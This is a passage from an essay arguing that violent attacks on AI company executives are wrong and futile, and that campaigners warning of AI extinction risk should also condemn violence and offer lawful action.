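Everyone, including AI executives and their families and neighbours, has a right not to be burned in their home, and a stranger's forecast doesn't cancel it. The campaigners' strongest complaint against AI companies is that a few private people have decided, on their own judgement, to gamble with other people's lives, and someone who attacks an executive's home does the same. A government that enforces a halt to AI development also relies on force in the end, as it does with any law, but it acts under rules that voters can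 change and courts can review.

An attack would also be very unlikely to work. If an executive died, the company would appoint another, its rivals would carry on, and the models and the knowledge of how to build them would still exist. Companies would probably become more secretive, and officials who might have met campaigners would have a good reason to refuse. People who defend an attack compare it to diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but diverting the trolley certainly saves the five. Online applause doesn't improve the odds, since enjoying an attack on a billionaire isn't the same as asking a senator for a treaty. The experiments on radical tactics don't justify an attack either, because a small rise in approval for a moderate group doesn't show whether an act was right or what the police, the courts and Congress would do next.

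Finally, someone who has concluded that they alone must act is badly placed to judge whether they should. Fixed rules against violence exist for such cases, because a person in that position is often frightened and isolated, with few people who will argue with them, and so is more likely to make a mistake.

Campaigners who warn large audiences plainly about extinction have to consider the risk that a listener will wrongly conclude that violence is justified. If each listener had, say, a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 1% in an audience of 1,000, but it is almost certain in an audience of a million. That isn't a good reason to hide the danger. Transformer points out that decades of blunt warnings about climate change haven't led to the attacks on oil executives that might have been feared, and suggests that organised politics gives angry people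 something better to do. But a campaigner who tells a million people that they may all die should also tell them in the same speech that violence is wrong and would not save them, and give them something lawful to do the next day.
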